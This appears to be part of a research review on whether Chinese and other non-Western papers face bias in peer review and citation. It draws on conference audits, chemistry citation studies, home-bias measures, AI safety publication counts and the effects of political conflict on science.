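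Among these papers, chairs accepted those from outside the West 2.6 points less often than Western papers with the same scores when a preprint had revealed the authors, but 1.8 points more often when no preprint had. This difference is the audit's most suggestive country result. The overall figure of 0.4 does not show it, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

If the names made the difference, chairs may have marked down papers they recognised as Chinese or Indian, but they may equally have been reacting to unfamiliar universities. Decisions show a similar pattern for prestige, and because Ibrahim and colleagues analysed country and prestige separately, prestige could explain some of the country gap.

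Authors also choose whether to post a preprint. Western authors might post only the work they are proudest of, while Chinese authors post everything quickly so that nobody else publishes the idea first. The Western preprints might then be better than their scores indicate, and a chair who noticed this would be right to favour them. The chair also may not have seen the preprint, even if one existed. Ibrahim and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and left it out of their main set of tests.

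Elazar and colleagues give another reason for caution. They matched each early preprint with a similar paper whose authors hadn't posted early, and used later citations to adjust for quality. Early posting had little effect on acceptance, under four points in seven of nine versions of the analysis. The effect didn't differ significantly between higher- and lower-ranked institutions, and they didn't compare it across countries.

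Ibrahim and colleagues report later citations for borderline papers as a whole, not separately for those with preprints. Analyzing the papers with preprints separately could help settle the question. Chairs seem to accept non-Western papers with preprints less often. If the ones they accept are also later cited more than their Western counterparts, both findings would point to a higher bar for non-Western papers. The review records are public, so other researchers could check.

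### The 2026 papers

Before collecting data from the 2026 conference, Ibrahim and colleagues planned to repeat the acceptance comparison on it. Among 5,486 borderline papers, chairs accepted those from outside the West 1.5 percentage points less often than Western papers with the same scores. About 23% of random shuffles produced a gap that large, so the result is weak evidence of a disadvantage. The papers are too recent to repeat the citation comparison.

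The audit doesn't mention that reviewing was also abnormal that year. In November 2025, ICLR learned that a software bug had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. People had copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and circulated them online. The organisers reset every score to its value before the discussion period and assigned each paper a new area chair.

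As a result, chairs could have learned who wrote many papers that had no preprint. They also had to rely more on their own judgement, because the scores no longer reflected reviewers' views after reading the authors' replies. Either change could have widened the gaps by prestige and country. ICLR later reported that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, but didn't break this down by country. The conference was due to announce its decisions in January 2026, two months before the NeurIPS sanctions dispute, so the audit can't show whether that dispute had any effect.

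### Bias in the scores themselves

Because the audit compares papers with equal scores, it can't detect prejudice that lowered the scores themselves. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (Manzoor and Shah, 2020) studied the scores directly, using ICLR's switch to double-blind review in 2018. In 2017, when reviewers could see the names, papers with at least one author in the United States or Canada scored 0.665 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale. In 2018, with the names hidden, the advantage was 0.297 points.

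A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as harsher reviewers. The North American advantage fell by 0.37 points, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.69, and didn't change significantly in either of the next two years. Visible names therefore probably explain about half of the advantage in 2017. But those names included famous universities and companies, and the other group included Britain and Germany as well as China.

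Reviewers who can't see authors' names can still notice their English. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) analysed 76,453 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2024. Papers with more authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken got lower ratings and more criticism of their writing, even after the study adjusted for what reviewers said about the science. Most of these gaps narrowed only slightly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but papers from China no longer got below-average ratings.

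Political suspicion can't easily explain this change, since relations between Washington and Beijing were poor throughout. Better English is a more natural explanation, though Lepp and Smith's data can't prove it, and Chinese research may also have improved.

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 conference participants. Some said that missing plurals or wrong tenses made them think an author wasn't a native English speaker, and that this lowered their trust in the science. A Chinese reviewer graded papers more harshly when he thought they came from China, because he believed anyone studying computer science at an elite university there should write better English. Others had begun to treat ChatGPT's style as the new sign of a non-native author. One of them realised during the interview that she distrusted non-native authors whether or not they used ChatGPT.

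A paper's subject can also count against it. Two of Lepp and Smith's interviewees thought reviewers valued work less if it wasn't about English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines this bias in reviews of language-processing research and treats it as separate from any bias about the authors. A Chinese-language safety test such as FLAMES could face this bias even if all its authors worked in California.

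## Whether Chinese papers are cited less than comparable ones

If researchers abroad build on a paper after a conference publishes it, the evidence appears mostly in the reference lists of their own papers. Databases hold billions of these references, so investigators can compare how often Americans cite Chinese work with how often they cite similar work from Germany or Japan.

### What a citation shows

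A citation shows that a researcher knew about the cited paper. They may have rerun its experiment, or skimmed the abstract because they wanted a reference for an introductory sentence. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them or to please a possible reviewer. Citation counts are therefore a reasonable guide to what other researchers have noticed, but a poor guide to what companies and governments use, because much use leaves no citation.

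*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that Chinese AI papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2019. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers 692 papers on fairness in AI, reports that China and India had the lowest median citations among the ten countries that published most. Both findings can be true, because a few highly cited papers can raise an average without changing the median, and the two studies cover different fields. Neither study compares Chinese papers with similar papers from elsewhere, and both figures combine Chinese and foreign citations.

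### The chemistry study

The most careful comparison so far is in chemistry, where China has long been strong. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, asked whether American chemists cite Chinese articles less than equally good articles from other foreign countries. They identified the 1% of senior authors who had published most in 31 leading journals, then excluded those based in the United States. This left 751 chemists, 156 of them in China.

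They first counted US citations to all chemistry articles from 2000 to 2018. Chinese articles had 48% fewer than articles from other foreign countries, partly because the Chinese articles were newer and had had less time to collect citations. Adjusting for publication year reduced the gap to 34%, and adjusting for the journal as well reduced it to 24%.

Articles in the same journal can still differ widely in quality, so Qiu and colleagues then matched individual articles written by the leading chemists. Each Chinese article needed at least one counterpart from another foreign country in the same journal and year, with a team of similar size and a senior author who had earned a doctorate at about the same time. The two also had to fall in the same band for citations from outside the United States, which the study used to measure quality. Because Chinese researchers cite one another so much,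 they gave less weight to citations from an article's own country wherever these were unusually common. The matching left 6,905 Chinese articles and 9,287 from other foreign countries.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for later papers by US authors that might have cited each article. To find ones on closely related subjects, they used a tool in PubMed, a US government database of biomedical research, that finds papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. This produced 188,753 pairs of an article and a paper that could have cited it. The later paper cited the article in 3.2% of pairs. Chinese origin lowered the chance of a citation by 0.9 percentage points, or 28% of that baseline.

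The average article had about 12 potential American citers, so the discount amounts to roughly one lost citation for every ten Chinese articles. The estimate of the discount is also imprecise, since the rounded figures that Qiu and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 10% to 46%.

The 28% figure applies only to closely related papers, which made up 14% of the American papers that cited the matched articles. Qiu and colleagues prefer this narrow group because it excludes many citations that authors add for show, but it may also exclude real use by chemists in neighbouring subfields. The study's averages imply that the Chinese articles received about 3.0 US citations each in total and the others about 3.5. That difference is about 15%, before the study's further adjustments, so the citation gap may be smaller among American chemists in general than among those working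 on the same problem.

The main result held when Qiu and colleagues ignored home citations, and when they dropped citations from the matching. Adjusting for subfield, geographic distance and whether the author's country was English-speaking made almost no difference. They also found a similar discount in how US patents cite scientific articles, which is useful evidence because a patent is closer to practical use than another paper.

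### Weak networks or suspicion of China

Qiu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that American chemists are less aware of Chinese work, because chemists in China have fewer American contacts. Their main evidence is that the discount was less than half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. They also report no discount when the citing paper had an author with a Chinese name, or for the few Chinese chemists who concentrated most heavily on a single subfield.

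Based on the rounded figures, the estimated benefit of American training is less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. For citing papers with a Chinese-named author, the estimated discount was still about 14% of the baseline, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero and is also hard to distinguish from the full 28%.

Qiu and colleagues tested for ethnic hostility by looking at 40 researchers with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China. If anything, Americans cited these researchers slightly more than others. Prejudice against Chinese people should have affected them too, so the result is evidence against ethnic hostility. However, the sample is small, and 29 of the 40 worked in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore.

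But readers could be suspicious of the country and not of Chinese ethnicity. An American who distrusts institutions under the Chinese government has no reason to distrust a laboratory in Taipei, whatever the names on its papers. The test of Chinese names can't detect this suspicion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out hostility to China's political institutions, because their sample contains no foreign researchers working in China.

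The other evidence that networks affect citations is also consistent with suspicion of China. A doctorate from Berkeley gives a chemist American contacts but may also reassure a wary American reader. American researchers with Chinese names probably know more people in China and may also be less suspicious of Chinese universities.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis for Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada, and found no significant discount for any of them. Japan is about as far from the United States as China is and isn't English-speaking, so distance and language can't be the whole explanation. However, Japan is an American ally, and its chemists have had longer to build ties with American ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of suspicion from that of professional networks. Swiss and German articles had large premiums, of 74% and 59%. Some of these articles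 were in the group that Qiu and colleagues compared with China, so part of the Chinese discount may reflect the Swiss and German premiums.

The citation discount showed no clear trend for articles published between 2000 and 2018. If weak networks were the cause, it should have shrunk as more Chinese chemists trained in America and went home. If political suspicion were the cause, it should have grown as relations worsened. But most of those years came before the China Initiative, and studies of citations after such political shocks test the suspicion explanation more directly.

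The discount could also be warranted. Qiu and colleagues checked whether Chinese articles fared worse in subfields where journals had retracted papers, as they would if readers were worried about reliability. The additional discount in those subfields was 0.4 percentage points, smaller than its standard error of 0.6. But only about 4% of the Chinese articles were in such subfields, so the test was weak. It also wouldn't detect a slight distrust of Chinese chemistry as a whole.

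Studying scientists who change countries is a better way to separate these explanations. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, followed 8,179 researchers who had moved abroad once. The researchers soon collaborated mostly with people in their new country, but where their citations came from changed little. If readers judged papers mainly by the country in the affiliation, we would expect a larger change. However, Wu and colleagues pooled moves between all countries, so the average could hide a drop for people moving to China.

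A study limited to moves between the United States and China could be more revealing. A chemist who leaves Stanford for Peking University keeps most of their American contacts, at least at first. If American citations to the chemist's new papers fell immediately, that would suggest readers were reacting to the country, while a slow decline over ten years would suggest the contacts were fading.

### Beyond chemistry

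Wu and colleagues also estimated how readily countries cite one another, using 39 million articles from 2000 to 2022. Their model accounts for how much each city publishes, how far apart cities are, and each city's general tendency to attract citations. Other countries cited China less than expected, although the gap narrowed over time. The imbalance was especially large between China and the United States. Chinese papers cited American ones far more readily than the reverse, and American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research.

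The size of the worldwide shortfall depends on the model's assumptions. If every foreign country cites Chinese cities at a low rate, that could reflect the cities' research or a reluctance to cite China, and the data alone do little to show how much is due to each. The imbalance between China and the United States is easier to establish because it rests on differences between pairs of countries. Vincent Traag, whose definitions of bias and disparity appear earlier, is a co-author, and he and his colleagues concede that some of these country effects may be disparities rather than biases.

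An older study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about China. It compared citations with textual similarity across nearly 20 million papers in 150 fields, published up to 2012. Times Higher Education's *Citation bias 'unfairly rewards' US and UK science* (2022) reported that China was among the countries whose papers received more citations than similar work from elsewhere. According to Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations and the gap is growing*, Chinese papers were under-cited in the 1980s and 1990s, but this changed in the 2000s.

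The findings may differ because the studies used different comparison groups. A Chinese paper could attract more citations than a similar one from Brazil or Egypt and fewer than one from Germany. The chemistry study compared China with countries that have strong research traditions, so the citation gap it found doesn't imply that Chinese papers are cited less than those from the rest of the world as a whole.

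### The dispute over how much China cites itself

More than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, so total citations are a poor measure of foreign uptake. Researchers disagree about whether this high share reflects an unusual preference for domestic work, called home bias, or just the size of Chinese science. Measuring home bias requires an estimate of how often a country without it would cite its own papers.

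The three economists behind the chemistry study proposed a simple benchmark. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, counted 202 million citations to articles in 461 top journals published from 2000 to 2021. They reasoned that if nationality played no part, a country with 15% of the world's papers would supply 15% of the citations to everyone's work, including its own. Home bias is then:

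home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, which produced about 14.9% of the papers. The difference, a home bias of 42.3 percentage points, was the largest of any major country. India and Iran each had a home bias of 23.2 points, and the United States had 15.9. China's home bias was 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and rose steadily after that.

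Qiu and colleagues then recalculated the citation rankings, counting home citations only up to the number their benchmark predicts. China's total fell from 16.9 million to just under 10 million, and China dropped from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

In August 2026, three researchers at Chinese institutions reported in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* that China's home bias in citations is ordinary and shrinking (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026). They used a null model, a randomised version of the real citation network, to estimate how often Chinese papers would cite other Chinese papers by chance. They shuffled the references among more than 44 million papers ten times, keeping the publication years, the length of each paper's reference list and the number of citations it received. They then divided the actual rate by the expected rate,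 so a ratio of 1 means no home bias.

China's ratio was above 1, like those of the United States, India, Britain and Germany. But it had been falling for about 15 years, and for citations received it was among the lower in the group. The raw share of home citations rose over the same period because China was publishing much more.

The share of a country's references that go to domestic papers can rise while its bias toward those papers falls. Suppose the country's share of world papers grows from 30% to 45%, while domestic papers grow from 50% to 60% of its references.

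| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's papers | 30% | 45% |
| Share of references to domestic papers | 50% | 60% |
| Difference | 20 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Chance of citing a given domestic paper, relative to a foreign one | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

All three measures of bias fall here, but they don't always agree. One reason for the dispute is that Qiu and colleagues subtract the benchmark while Deng and colleagues divide by it. Dividing the figures in *Paper tiger?* gives a ratio of about 3.8 for China, 7 for India and 15 for Iran, so China no longer comes first. The difference in method can't fully explain the dispute, though, because the American ratio is only 1.75, less than half of China's.

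Timing probably matters as well. China's share of articles in top journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period, but the headline figure uses a single average. A Chinese article from 2012 collected most of its citations later, when China was publishing far more, so the benchmark for home citations is probably too low. If China's share had been 22% when the citing papers came out, China's ratio would be 2.6 instead of 3.8. Deng and colleagues avoid this by keeping publication years fixed.

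Their method has two weaknesses that make China look less biased. The shuffled network keeps the number of citations each paper received, so if Chinese researchers inflate one another's counts, the expected rate of domestic citation rises too, which hides some of the bias. The ratio also tends to fall as a country's share of research grows, even if citing habits stay the same. In the example, if researchers had gone on citing a given domestic paper 2.3 times as readily as a foreign one, the ratio would still have dropped from 1.67 to 1.46. Some of the decline that Deng and colleagues found may therefore reflect China's growing share of research rather than a change in whom its researchers cite.

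Neither group's main figure accounts for countries specialising in different fields. If China produces a large share of the world's work on batteries, Chinese battery researchers have good reason to cite mostly Chinese papers. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for broad fields in a separate analysis and still found an unusually strong Chinese home bias, but those fields are too broad to capture such specialisation. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation may affect their results.

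Undercitation abroad can also look like home bias. Suppose a country's papers receive 50 citations from home and 50 from abroad. If foreigners then cite them half as often, the home share rises from 50% to 67%, even though researchers at home cite the papers as often as before. If all foreign researchers cited Chinese papers 28% less than they should, as the chemistry discount suggests, removing that discount would lower China's home share from 57% to about 49%. So undercitation abroad might explain some of China's home bias, but not most of it.

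Deng and colleagues may have a stake in the answer, since the Chinese government funded their work through a project for its next five-year plan. But *Paper tiger?* also had Chinese state funding, and its first author, Shumin Qiu, works at a university in Shanghai, yet its conclusion was unflattering to China. A reader would learn very little from sorting these papers by country, but the benchmarks are simple enough to compare directly.

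The easiest way to measure foreign uptake is to exclude citations from a paper's own country, since both sides of this dispute would count a German citation of a Chinese paper the same way.

### Citations and joint papers in AI

AI research shows a similar separation between the United States and China. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) mapped citations and co-authorship between countries using nearly two million AI papers. They compared each year's links with those in 500 random networks in which every country kept, on average, the same number of partner countries and the same total volume of links.

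Researchers in the United States and China cite each other and write papers together more than those in any other pair of countries. These citations and joint papers have increased, but more slowly than the size of the two countries' research would predict, and the shortfall has widened since the 2000s. Gallo and colleagues describe the two countries as poles around which others arrange themselves. Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both.

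Politics doesn't explain this pattern very well. The gap between the two countries began to widen long before the China Initiative of 2018. South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States in AI research, even though they depend on American military support. Their researchers may simply have been responding to the growth of science in China, a large neighbour.

Gallo and colleagues also add together citations in both directions, so their results don't show which country is neglecting the other. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that Chinese AI researchers work more on computer vision and robotics than American ones do, so differences in subject could account for some of the gap. The AI papers in the network end in 2021, before ChatGPT and most current work on language model safety.

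Brookings describes a city-level analysis of about 2.2 million AI papers up to 2019. Researchers in Western cities cited Beijing's papers less than its share of the world's papers would predict, while Beijing's researchers cited both Eastern and Western work heavily. The benchmark doesn't adjust for quality, so the analysis shows a disparity but doesn't establish that Beijing's papers were cited less because they came from China.

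*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined about 70,000 papers on natural language processing. American, British and Canadian papers had the highest average citations, and gaps between countries remained after adjusting for where a paper appeared and its subfield. Much of the gap in averages came from a few very famous papers. Medians were much closer, at six citations for American papers and three for Indian ones in 2021. Rungta and colleagues did not investigate the causes.

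Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers are cited unusually often. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) compared joint AI papers with others from the same year, with the same team size and a senior author at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations in their first two years throughout the period from 2000 to 2021. American-led papers received more citations with a Chinese co-author only in about the last five years of that period.

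This might mean that an American name helps a Chinese paper reach American readers or reassures them. The work may also be better, because researchers are likely to save their strongest ideas for difficult international projects. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same senior author and found the same broad pattern, which rules out differences between senior authors as the explanation, but not differences between their projects. Joint papers were also published at a higher rate at five leading conferences with double-blind review, which suggests at least some of the advantage comes from quality.

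Citations from each partner's home country complicate the result. AlShebli and colleagues excluded American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones. But an American-led paper with a co-author in Beijing may gain readers in China, and their citations remain in the count. Chinese-led papers also did better with partners from India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with American ones, which would be surprising if collaboration helped mainly by reassuring suspicious Americans.

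In the chemistry study, by contrast, having an American co-author made no clear difference. Fewer than 3% of the matched Chinese articles had one, so that study could easily have missed a benefit.

### Counts of AI safety papers

ETO also counts AI safety papers by country. In the table, a paper counts for a country if at least one author works there, and growth is the increase in annual output from 2019 to 2024.

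| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 |

According to ETO's *AI safety* page, Chinese papers have 26% fewer citations on average than American ones, but more than German or Japanese ones. Much of China's output is recent, so its papers have had less time to be cited. This probably also explains part of India's low average.

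Citations from within China have the opposite effect. ETO doesn't publish the share of citations that come from a paper's own country, but the shares in *Paper tiger?* give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If those shares applied to AI safety, a Chinese paper would have about 15 foreign citations and an American one about 30. A German paper would have at least 23, putting Germany ahead of China.

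Relative to its share of all safety papers, China is about as well represented among the most cited ones as the United States. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* looked at the most cited tenth of safety papers from each year between 2018 and 2023, which removes most of the effect of a paper's age. Chinese authors appeared on 12% of all safety papers and 18% of the most cited ones. For American authors the shares were 30% and 44%, so both countries were about one and a half times as common among the most cited papers as overall. European authors appeared on 18% of all the papers and 17% of the most cited. There is no sign here of a heavy citation penalty on Chinese safety papers, though citations from within China could be hiding one.

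ETO defines safety much more broadly than Concordia AI does. Its Chinese total averages about 94 papers a month, while Concordia counted about 15 a month in its 2024 report. ETO also selects papers with a machine-learning model, which makes mistakes. ETO's figures are therefore weak evidence about specialised work on alignment or on monitoring agents. They also omit papers published only in Chinese, which foreign readers are the least likely to find.

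None of these counts shows whether Chinese papers are cited less because of their origin, since ETO doesn't match papers on topic or quality. No published study appears to have done this matching for AI safety.

### A study that could find a discount in AI safety

Researchers could adapt the chemistry design by matching Chinese safety papers with papers from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Germany on topic, date, venue, team size and code availability. They could use citations from countries other than China and the United States as a rough measure of quality. For each matched paper, they would find later American papers on the same problem and record which ones cited it.

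Papers by researchers who had recently moved into or out of China would help separate the effect of the country from the effect of the individual. The study could also compare papers on technical subjects, such as agent monitoring, with papers on politically sensitive ones, such as the safety of a leading Chinese model, where the author may have a stake in the answer.

Sample size would be a serious problem. The chemistry study had 6,905 Chinese articles, and its estimate was only about three times its standard error. ETO's broad definition yields almost the same number of Chinese safety papers. A narrower one might yield 700, and if citation patterns were the same as in chemistry, a study of that size could reliably detect a citation discount only if it were around 80% or larger. Safety researchers cite recent work heavily, so each paper would have more potential citers, which would help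 somewhat.

Citations alone wouldn't show whether Americans had overlooked a Chinese paper or had seen it and distrusted it. Investigators could study only American researchers who have cited a foreign safety tool, and so know it exists, and check how many ran it in their own experiments. If 40% of those who cited a Korean monitor tested it, but only 20% of those who cited an equally accessible Chinese one did, lack of awareness could not explain the difference. The investigators would then need to look at company rules and security concerns as well as doubts about the research.

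## What political conflict does to citation and collaboration

A citation gap that has lasted twenty years could come from suspicion, weak networks or lower-quality research. A sudden political break makes these causes easier to tell apart, because a country's research doesn't get worse overnight. Economists therefore treat wars and diplomatic crises as natural experiments, and compare citations the crisis should have affected with citations it shouldn't have. But a crisis cuts off contacts as well as making readers hostile, so the effects of suspicion and weak networks are still hard to separate.

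### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, early in the First World War, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 science Nobel laureates, published a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions. After the war, Allied scientists set up the International Research Council, which excluded scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers. The boycott kept Germans out of about 85% of international conferences in 1920 and about half in 1925, and officially ended in 1926. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, where the leading physicists met, invited only one German, Albert Einstein, in 1921 and 1924. He declined the 1924 invitation because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

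Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effect on citations in 35,126 papers from 160 leading journals, published between 1905 and 1930. They sorted each paper's references to recent research, meaning work from the previous five years, by where the cited authors worked. Their yearly estimates imply roughly these shares:

| Source of the cited research | Before the war | Around 1919 |
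|---|---|---|
| Same country | 61% | 78% |
| Foreign countries on the same side | 14% | 14% |
| Countries on the other side | 26% | 7% |

The home share exceeded the enemy share by 35 percentage points before the war and by 71 points around 1919. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of the war and the boycott on this gap is therefore 36 points, assuming the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

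Over the whole period after 1914, the gap was on average 22 percentage points wider than before, which Iaria and colleagues describe as a decline of about 85% from the prewar enemy share. That overstates the loss, because a reference that moves from a German paper to an American one lowers one share and raises the other, widening the gap twice. The enemy share itself seems to have fallen by nearly half, from about 26% to about 14%.

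War also disrupted science between friendly countries. The gap between home research and research from foreign allies widened by 7 points, so the division into enemy camps accounts for about 15 of the 22 points. A decline in the quality of German science can't explain the result, because German papers would then have cited Allied research more, but they cited it less.

### Late journals or unwilling readers

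Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached them about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days. It was still close to 150 days in 1919 and about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to prewar papers to find out whether scientists didn't know about enemy research or refused to cite it. Libraries already held these papers, so late deliveries couldn't affect them, but a scientist who refused on principle to cite Germans would presumably have stopped citing them too. Citations to prewar foreign papers did not fall much during the war or the boycott. The main result also hardly changed when chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused particular resentment, were excluded. Iaria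 and colleagues conclude that most scientists didn't know about recent work from the other side.

Their test is good evidence that scientists didn't refuse to cite German work, but weaker evidence that they didn't refuse to read it. A chemist who stopped reading German journals in 1919 could still have cited the German papers he had read as a student. The timing gives some reason to suspect that this happened. During the boycott, a delay of 100 to 150 days can't have hidden much of the previous five years' research, yet the citation gap was slightly wider than during the war (25 points above its prewar level, against 22). Missed conferences may explain this, and other libraries probably waited longer than Harvard, but some scientists may also have lost interest in German research.

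Scientists who had depended on enemy research produced less after losing access to it. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to top research were to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. These results held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths and for fighting on a country's own territory.

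Readers today don't wait 500 days for a foreign paper, so a political dispute would have to reduce uptake in other ways, such as through visas, conferences, students or attitudes.

### Citations between the United States and China after 2016

Relations between the United States and China worsened from about 2016 without a war. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) studied citations between American and Chinese papers in science, engineering and medicine from 2011 to 2019. For Chinese teams, they compared the share of references going to American papers with the share going to British ones. For American teams, they compared the share going to Chinese papers with the same share among British teams.

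The table expresses each estimated change after 2016 as a percentage of the average share. "Top" papers are the most-cited 1% in their field.

| References counted | Chinese teams citing US work | US teams citing Chinese work | US teams with an ethnically Chinese member citing Chinese work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6% | −1% | −25% |
| Recent papers | −10% | +1% | −21% |
| Top papers | −4% | −1% | −25% |
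| Recent top papers | −12% | −1% | −32% |

Chance could easily explain any of the changes in the middle column, but not those in the other two.

Chinese teams thus turned away from American research, especially recent frontier work. Flynn and colleagues argue that this reflects a real loss of knowledge, because a change in citation habits alone would have affected old and new papers equally. But a patriotic author might also find it easier to omit a recent American paper than a widely cited classic.

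A more serious objection to the Chinese result is that Chinese teams may have been replacing foreign references with domestic ones. This is plausible because Chinese science was improving quickly. Chinese papers gave about 21% of their references to American work and only 4% to British work, so replacing 8% of all foreign references would have lowered the American share by far more points than the British share and narrowed the gap by about the amount observed. The best evidence against this explanation is that the two shares moved in parallel until 2016 and then abruptly stopped doing so, although Chinese science had been improving for years.

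The timing of the break is also a slight problem for the political explanation. Many papers that appeared in 2016 were finished in 2015, and most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, well before Donald Trump's election. Flynn and colleagues point to hostile rhetoric during the campaign, but a response that early would have been remarkably fast.

### What the asymmetry means for suspicion

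On average, American citations to Chinese papers did not fall after 2016, although a fall would be expected if political tension makes Western readers distrust those papers. The estimate makes a drop of more than about 9% unlikely, so suspicion probably had not become a major new obstacle in the United States by 2019, at least compared with Britain.

If British researchers grew as wary of China as American ones did, comparing the two groups would show no effect, even if both cited much less Chinese work than they otherwise would have. A comparison with researchers in a country on better terms with Beijing would help.

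The result also concerns a change, not the starting level. The citation discount on Chinese chemistry, for example, showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018. Long-standing distrust or weak networks would fit both findings, as long as neither got worse.

The average is also weak evidence about AI. Flynn and colleagues pooled 11 fields, only one of which was computing, and nearly half of the American and British papers were biomedical. Their data end in 2019, before the pandemic, ChatGPT and most of the American export controls on advanced chips. A reader who saw no reason to distrust a Chinese paper on cell biology in 2018 might still distrust one on AI agents in 2026.

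The last column of the table is harder to explain by ordinary prejudice. The American teams that cut back on citing Chinese work were those with at least one ethnically Chinese member, as inferred by software from authors' names. These teams made up roughly a quarter of the sample and had cited Chinese papers at nearly twice the rate of other teams. Since the overall average barely moved, the other American teams must have cited Chinese work slightly more than before, relative to British teams.

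Flynn and colleagues think that ethnically Chinese scientists avoided these citations so they wouldn't draw attention to ties with China. That would be a rational precaution when prosecutors were charging academics over such ties, and it is unrelated to the quality of the cited paper. Another possibility is that Chinese students who would once have gone to America went to Britain instead and brought their knowledge of Chinese research with them. British teams would then have cited more Chinese work, and American teams would have fallen behind them even if no one was deliberately avoiding such citations.

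### Students and researchers of Chinese descent

Flynn and colleagues also examined the public CVs of about 129,000 doctoral students and found that, after 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, a drop of 15%. The drop was nearly 6 points among those from the most highly ranked universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries, and there was no sign that more stayed in China. Those who graduated in America became about 4% less likely to take their first job there.

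Visa policy doesn't seem to explain the drop in enrolment. Visa refusal rates for Chinese students did not jump in 2016, and the decline was concentrated in Republican-leaning states. Two universities supplied figures on applications, which come before any decision on admission or a visa. Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to others at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but there was no such fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Two universities are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is consistent with students avoiding places they thought unwelcoming.

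The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States also fell, by about 8% compared with similar colleagues and by about 11% in American journals. They became about 10% more likely to stop publishing. The decline was about as large among those with no recorded link to China, such as a co-author, grant or former address there. Scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research showed no clear loss of output by 2019.

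*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened after the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities in August 2018 to look into undisclosed foreign ties. Jia and colleagues followed 35,140 life scientists in America who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. The NIH had investigated only a few hundred of these scientists.

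From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group, and those papers collected about 10% fewer citations in total. The decline began before the pandemic. It was larger in fields where Americans and Chinese had worked together most, but no larger at universities with publicly known investigations.

Jia and colleagues say they can't tell whether other researchers had become reluctant to cite these scientists or whether the scientists' work had become weaker. Their finding that citations also fell for papers the scientists had written only with colleagues in America makes reluctance less likely, because a reader of such a paper would rarely know that its author had once worked with a laboratory in Shanghai. Some of the missing citations may also have been from Chinese researchers, because joint papers attract readers in both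 countries.

The 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed described more practical losses. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment in China or to the students they used to recruit there. Several had decided against new projects with Chinese partners because a mistake on a disclosure form now seemed too dangerous. The sample is small and mostly senior, but these accounts fit the fall in output.

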